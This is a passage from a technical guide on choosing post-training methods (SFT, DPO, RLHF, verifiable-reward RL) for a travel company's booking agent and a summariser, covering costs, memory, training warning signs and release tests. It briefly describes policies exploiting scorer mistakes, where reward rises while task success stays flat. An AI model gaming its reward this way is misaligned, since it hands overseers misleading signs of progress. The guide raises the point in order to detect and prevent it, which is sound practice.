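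This approach could suit a new tool. The travel company has no preference pairs for visa applications, but its staff could write 128 correct trajectories and add them to online training in the simulator. Yan, Schwing and Wang tested only single-turn mathematics, so an agent may need more examples, and the company would have to mask the tool results.

Separate stages are not always worth the trouble. Mellum 2's developers twice went straight from SFT to reinforcement learning, producing one model that answers directly and another that reasons at length. Lanchantin and colleagues found that a single run with a verifier for maths and a reward model for chat gave better average results than training on either task alone, and better chat results than training only on chat. The travel company could likewise skip DPO and reward both correct bookings and good replies in one online run, but it would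 need a scorer for replies that the policy couldn't easily exploit. DPO needs no such scorer because it learns directly from the raters' choices.

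## Making the choice within a budget

A team can answer four questions before it pays for a training run: whether a program can check success, whether the preference pairs cover the deployment, whether any scorer is accurate enough, and whether the agent can run safely in a simulator. The answers largely determine whether to use DPO, RLHF, verifiable rewards or a combination.

### Four questions in order

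The team should first determine whether a program can check success, because a reliable check gives online training a reward that doesn't depend on the old preference pairs. If a program can, the team should run its current model on a few hundred checked tasks. Verma expects reinforcement learning to help when the model solves roughly 20% to 80% of them, because a model that solves almost none gives training almost nothing to reinforce, and one that solves nearly all has little left to gain.

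If staff can write the correct output, SFT may beat both preference methods. Hossain and Karmaker (2026), in *Overlap, Unique and Conflict*, trained models to compare two accounts of the same event and extract the statements that agree, conflict or appear in only one. They used the same reference answers as SFT targets, as DPO's chosen responses and to compute GRPO's reward. On conflicting statements, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 22.7 with the best prompt, 50.8 after SFT, 39.5 after GRPO and 18.6 after DPO. DPO's rejected responses came mostly from a one-billion-parameter model, so its low score is also a reason not to assume that any weak model's output makes a good rejected response.

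If no program can check whether a response succeeds, what matters most is how well the preference pairs cover deployment. DPO is the cheap default when the pairs contain the inputs seen in deployment and the kinds of response the policy writes. Otherwise, the team needs new responses from the policy and a way to score them.

The labelled deployment sample shows how accurate that scorer is. If the policy makes two attempts at a task and the scorer picks the better one with probability a, it achieves a fraction 2a − 1 of the improvement over a random pick that a perfect scorer would bring. This fraction is 10% at an accuracy of 55%, 30% at 65% and 60% at 80%. Reinforcement learning can also exploit the scorer's mistakes, so about 70% accuracy on the slice that matters seems a sensible minimum, though this is a judgement and no experiment has established it. The best general scorers for tool-use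 trajectories only just reach that level.

The last question is whether the agent can act safely in a simulator. Sampling text replies is always safe, but Verma insists that an agent with real tools should never train on the live system, because exploration could repeat an irreversible action thousands of times. Zhou and colleagues warn that even read-only searches can exceed an outside provider's rate limits when GRPO sends them in bursts.

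| Program can check success | Pairs cover deployment | Scorer is accurate enough | Agent can run safely | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | At least partly | – | Yes | SFT, DPO, then reinforcement learning with a verifiable reward |
| Yes | No | – | Yes | SFT, then reinforcement learning with a verifiable reward |
| Yes | – | – | No | Label logged attempts with the program, then DPO |
| No | Yes | – | – | DPO |
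| No | No | Yes | Yes | Reward-model RLHF or online DPO |
| No | No | Yes | No | Label logged attempts with the scorer, then DPO |
| No | No | No | – | Collect data before training anything |

### What each method costs

DPO keeps two models in memory and PPO with a learned reward keeps four, but a frozen model needs far less memory than one in training. A model in training takes about 16 bytes per parameter with the usual settings for the Adam optimiser, and a frozen model takes 2. The table assumes that every model has 8 billion parameters.

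| Method | Models in training | Frozen models | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Policy | Reference | 144 GB |
| PPO, learned reward | Policy, value model | Reference, reward model | 288 GB |
| GRPO, learned reward | Policy | Reference, reward model | 160 GB |
| GRPO, verifiable reward, no KL penalty | Policy | None | 128 GB |

These totals exclude activations and the memory for generating responses. LoRA reduces these totals sharply. A DPO team can also compute the reference model's log-probabilities in advance and then unload that model.

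Computing time differs more. Hossain and Karmaker give the cleanest comparison because they used all three methods on one family of tasks. In *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter agent that runs commands in a sandboxed terminal for up to 64 turns. *Exploration-Preserving Policy Optimization* (2026) gives the computing time for ordinary GRPO on a 7-billion-parameter model, projected from a 100-step run. Of two 2026 papers on search agents, *Adaptive Information Control for Search-Augmented LLM Reasoning* reports using a server with eight A100s, and *Can David Beat Goliath?* reports using consumer graphics cards.

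| Training | Hardware | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Text extraction, SFT | One H100 | 11 |
| Text extraction, DPO | One H100 | 33 |
| Text extraction, GRPO | Two to four H100s | 160–320 |
| 7B model, GRPO, 900 steps | Eight H200s | 152 |
| Search agent, GRPO | RTX 3090s | 239 |
| Terminal agent, GRPO, 200 steps | H100s | 342 |
| Search agent, PPO, 1,000 steps | Eight A100s | 693 |

GRPO took five to ten times as many GPU-hours as DPO on the extraction tasks. Similarly, in Chen and Yuille's tool-use experiments, a GRPO step took about 8.5 times as long as a DPO step. Most of the difference comes from generating and grading responses. Generation took about 80% of GRPO's GPU time in the terminal experiments. In *SetGRPO* (2026), an 82-second GRPO step included 48 seconds of generation and 18 of grading. Using a separate reward model also requires more compute. The method in *Range-GRPO* (2026)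 needs four GPUs, while the method it is compared with needs a fifth for the reward model and 2.6 hours to prepare that model.

PPO's extra memory use can be worthwhile when trajectories take a lot of compute to generate. Wei and colleagues found that PPO with 128 trajectories per update matched GRPO with 512, using 91 GPU-hours instead of 342, plus roughly 50 to pretrain the value model. With 2,048 trajectories per update, the two methods performed equally well, and GRPO used 18% to 29% less compute. PPO's value model saw each task's target state and grading tests, which the policy did not, and many teams could give their own value models the same advantage. The terminal results come from one training run per setting, so a team should treat them as a reason to try PPO with small batches, not as a rule.

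Budgets often omit evaluation and failed runs. In one of Verma's multi-turn projects, a training step took about 50 seconds and a full validation pass took 68 minutes. Validating too often can add 40% to 70% to the total time. Verma advises reserving an extra 20% to 30% for failed runs, because the first one to three runs usually fail.

### Better data or a better algorithm

*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) is still the most direct evidence on where to spend a limited budget. In its tests on 13-billion-parameter models, PPO outperformed DPO by up to 2.5% in maths and 1.2% in general domains. Good preference data improved instruction following and truthfulness by up to 8%.

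Those headline figures aren't directly comparable, because the 8% is an improvement over the SFT model, while the others are PPO's lead over DPO. In the full results, the SFT model averaged 56.8 across the benchmarks. DPO on 14 different datasets gave averages from 51.5 to 61.0, so training on the worst dataset lowered the average by 5.3 points. On the five datasets that Ivison and colleagues used with both methods, PPO's average lead was 0.7 points. Better labels on UltraFeedback improved DPO by the same amount, from 60.3 with one overall rating per response to 61.0 with the average of ratings for separate qualities.

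The quality of the preference data mattered more than its quantity. HelpSteer's 9,270 pairs gave an average score of 58.0, and HH-RLHF's 158,530 pairs gave 58.1. A larger reward model was also a poor use of the budget for improving general performance. Going from 13 to 70 billion parameters raised PPO's score on grade-school maths from 53 to 58, but its overall average only from 62.2 to 62.8.

Later evidence mostly supports this. The comparison of 20 DPO variants found none that reliably beat the original DPO, while Olmo 3's developers got clear gains by changing which models wrote the preference pairs. With a quarter of their training data, Hossain and Karmaker got about 90% of SFT's improvement on the two hardest kinds of extraction. It therefore makes sense to buy data in batches and stop when the gains level off.

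In Lanchantin and colleagues' chat experiment, online DPO beat offline DPO by 30 points on AlpacaEval. This is the strongest evidence on the other side, but both methods used the same loss, and the gain came from fresher responses. A team should therefore spend first on tasks and labels from its deployment, then on fresh attempts, and then on comparing algorithms. For an agent, the data includes tasks with checkable outcomes.

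### A pilot for the travel company

The travel company first labels 300 pairs of trajectories from its deployment. If each judgement costs $6 and two people judge every pair, the labels cost $3,600. The best scorer ranks 80% of text-only pairs correctly but only 55% of tool pairs. By the formula above, it would achieve a tenth of the possible improvement on tool tasks, so the company can't rely on it for refunds.

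To price the options, suppose an H100 costs $3 an hour, an engineer $800 a day and a simulated customer 2 cents per conversation. A DPO run takes 33 GPU-hours, as in the extraction study, and the company does three. An online pilot consists of two 100-step runs with 512 conversations per step, or 102,400 conversations in total. If each step takes as much GPU time as the terminal agent's, the pilot uses 342 GPU-hours. Computing costs include 25% for failed runs.

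| Pilot | New labels | Engineering | Computing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on existing pairs | – | 5 days, $4,000 | $400 | $4,400 |
| DPO with 1,500 new tool pairs from logs | $9,000 | 5 days, $4,000 | $400 | $13,400 |
| Reward-model RLHF | $9,000 | 20 days, $16,000 | $3,900 | $28,900 |
| Verifiable reward | – | 20 days, $16,000 | $3,900 | $19,900 |
| DPO, then verifiable reward | – | 25 days, $20,000 | $4,300 | $24,300 |

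RLHF needs the new labels because the company's 500 tool pairs fall well short of Gao and colleagues' threshold of about 2,000 comparisons. Computing is a small part of every total. The largest item is the simulated booking system, which takes 15 of the engineering days in each online option. The company needs this simulator anyway because it can't test refunds on real customers. If it counts the simulator as a testing cost, the verifiable-reward pilot costs only $7,900.

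The company chooses DPO followed by training on a verifiable reward. It first runs SFT on staff-written trajectories that use the deployed tools, then a short DPO pass for tone, then online training in the simulator. A tone score counts only when the booking check passes.

Several results would change this decision. Suppose the agent handles 100,000 tool requests a year and each failure costs $4 in staff time. One percentage point of success is worth $4,000 a year, so the staged pilot has to beat DPO alone by about five points to repay its extra $19,900 within a year. The company should compare the two models on 1,000 held-out simulated tasks, where the difference has a standard error of about 2.2 points. If the staged model leads by less than five points, the company should release the DPO model. If DPO lowers success on tool tasks, the company should skip DPO and teach tone in the online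 stage. If its airline partners provide too little information to build a faithful simulator, the best alternative is DPO with 1,500 new tool pairs.

### A summariser and an agent with changing tools

Suppose the same company also wants summaries of support calls. Its current model wrote 8,000 pairs of summaries, and the staff who read the summaries chose between the two in each pair. A classifier barely distinguishes the calls in the pairs from this month's calls (AUC 0.54). No program can judge a summary, but the pairs cover the deployment, so the company chooses DPO, at a cost of about $4,400.

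The company then asks staff to compare 400 new summaries with the old model's. A win rate of 55% would be about two standard errors above a tie. If DPO scores lower than that, the company should re-examine its labels before trying another algorithm. If DPO succeeds, one round of online training is a reasonable experiment, because Swamy and colleagues found that online training improved summaries even after DPO on the same preferences. The company should keep the online-trained model only if staff prefer its summaries in another 400 comparisons. It should also check about 100 summaries against the call transcripts, since staff who never heard a call can easily prefer a summary that is fluent but wrong.

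An office assistant whose tools change every month needs a different plan. If it gets three new tools a month and the developer collects 1,500 new preference pairs to cover them, at $6 a pair, the data would cost $108,000 a year, and many of the pairs would be out of date before training finished. The developer should instead train the assistant to read tool descriptions. One way is to build a pool of simulated tools with checkable results, randomise their names and argument formats during SFT, and then use reinforcement learning with a verifiable reward. Preference pairs are still useful for tone if the developer varies the tool names in them too.

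Each month, the developer runs 50 tasks on each new tool. If success averages 70%, the standard error is 3.7 points for all 150 tasks and 6.5 for a single tool. If success on the new tools is 10 or more points lower than on familiar ones, the developer has good reason to add the new tools to the simulator and retrain. Otherwise, the developer can leave the model unchanged and improve any tool descriptions that cause mistakes. It should never give a retired tool's name to a tool with a different purpose, which Lv and colleagues found harmed even a model trained with GRPO. This plan is weakest when a tool requires an entirely new procedure, because staff may have to write demonstrations for it.

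### Warning signs during training

Verma reports that failing runs usually show warning signs 30 to 100 steps before the reward visibly breaks down. A team should choose its limits before training, when it has no result to defend.

| Warning sign | Action |
|---|---|
| The chosen responses' probability falls below the reference model's during DPO | Run held-out tasks. If success has fallen, return to an earlier checkpoint, then lower the learning rate or add an SFT term |
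| KL divergence rises beyond the level of earlier stable runs | Pause and read samples. Strengthen the KL penalty or stop earlier |
| Reward rises while task success stays flat | Stop, read the highest-scoring outputs and repair the reward. Restart from before the two separated |
| All attempts at a task get the same reward | Replace tasks that are too easy or too hard, or add demonstrations |
| Calls to held-out tools are invalid | Check the chat template and the parser, then vary names and schemas in training |
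| Outputs become nearly identical | Lower the learning rate. Stop if held-out success has also stalled |

A modest fall in the chosen responses' probability is normal if the team fine-tuned on them first. Otherwise it deserves prompt attention, as in Tang's failed checkpoints.

KL limits don't transfer well between projects, partly because some software reports KL per token and some per response. Verma suggests starting with a limit of about 0.5 and adjusting it after a few stable runs. The suggested floor for entropy, which falls as outputs become more alike, is 0.10 for ten consecutive steps. But low entropy alone isn't a failure, because a model also becomes more certain as it learns the right answer.

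A rising reward with flat task success is the most serious sign, and it can be hard to spot from the training score alone. In one of Verma's runs, that score stayed around 0.50 while the share of exactly correct answers fell from 26.8% to 19.9%.

### Tests before release

The final test needs tools and users that the team has kept out of every earlier stage, including SFT, the preference pairs, the reward model's data, the simulator tasks and the choice of checkpoint. The team should divide the data by customer, not by conversation, because one person's requests tend to resemble each other. Holding out a real tool would weaken the released agent, so the travel company could add two invented tools to its simulator and use them only for this test. One might be an existing tool under a new name, and the other might do something new.

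The test also has to be large enough. One of Verma's search agents scored 66.7% on about 36 trivia questions, but two later evaluations with 500 questions gave 44.0% and 55.6%. Verma now requires at least 500 held-out examples, the same evaluation script for the old and new models, and no more than about 5% of tool calls in an unreadable format. The team should also report results for refunds, cancellations and refusals separately, since the average can be good even when the model fails dangerously on refunds.

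The agent can complete the wrong task, so the travel company should count broken rules, loops, unnecessary transfers to staff and reversed refunds as well as completed tasks. It should also send at least one request through the actual serving software to confirm that the tool calls work.

The company can first release the new agent in dry-run mode, where the agent proposes actions and staff carry them out. It can then let the agent handle a small share of real requests, with a limit on refunds per hour and human confirmation for large refunds. If the new agent's refunds are reversed at a higher rate than the old agent's, the company should return to the old agent, add the failed conversations to the next training set, and keep those customers out of later tests.
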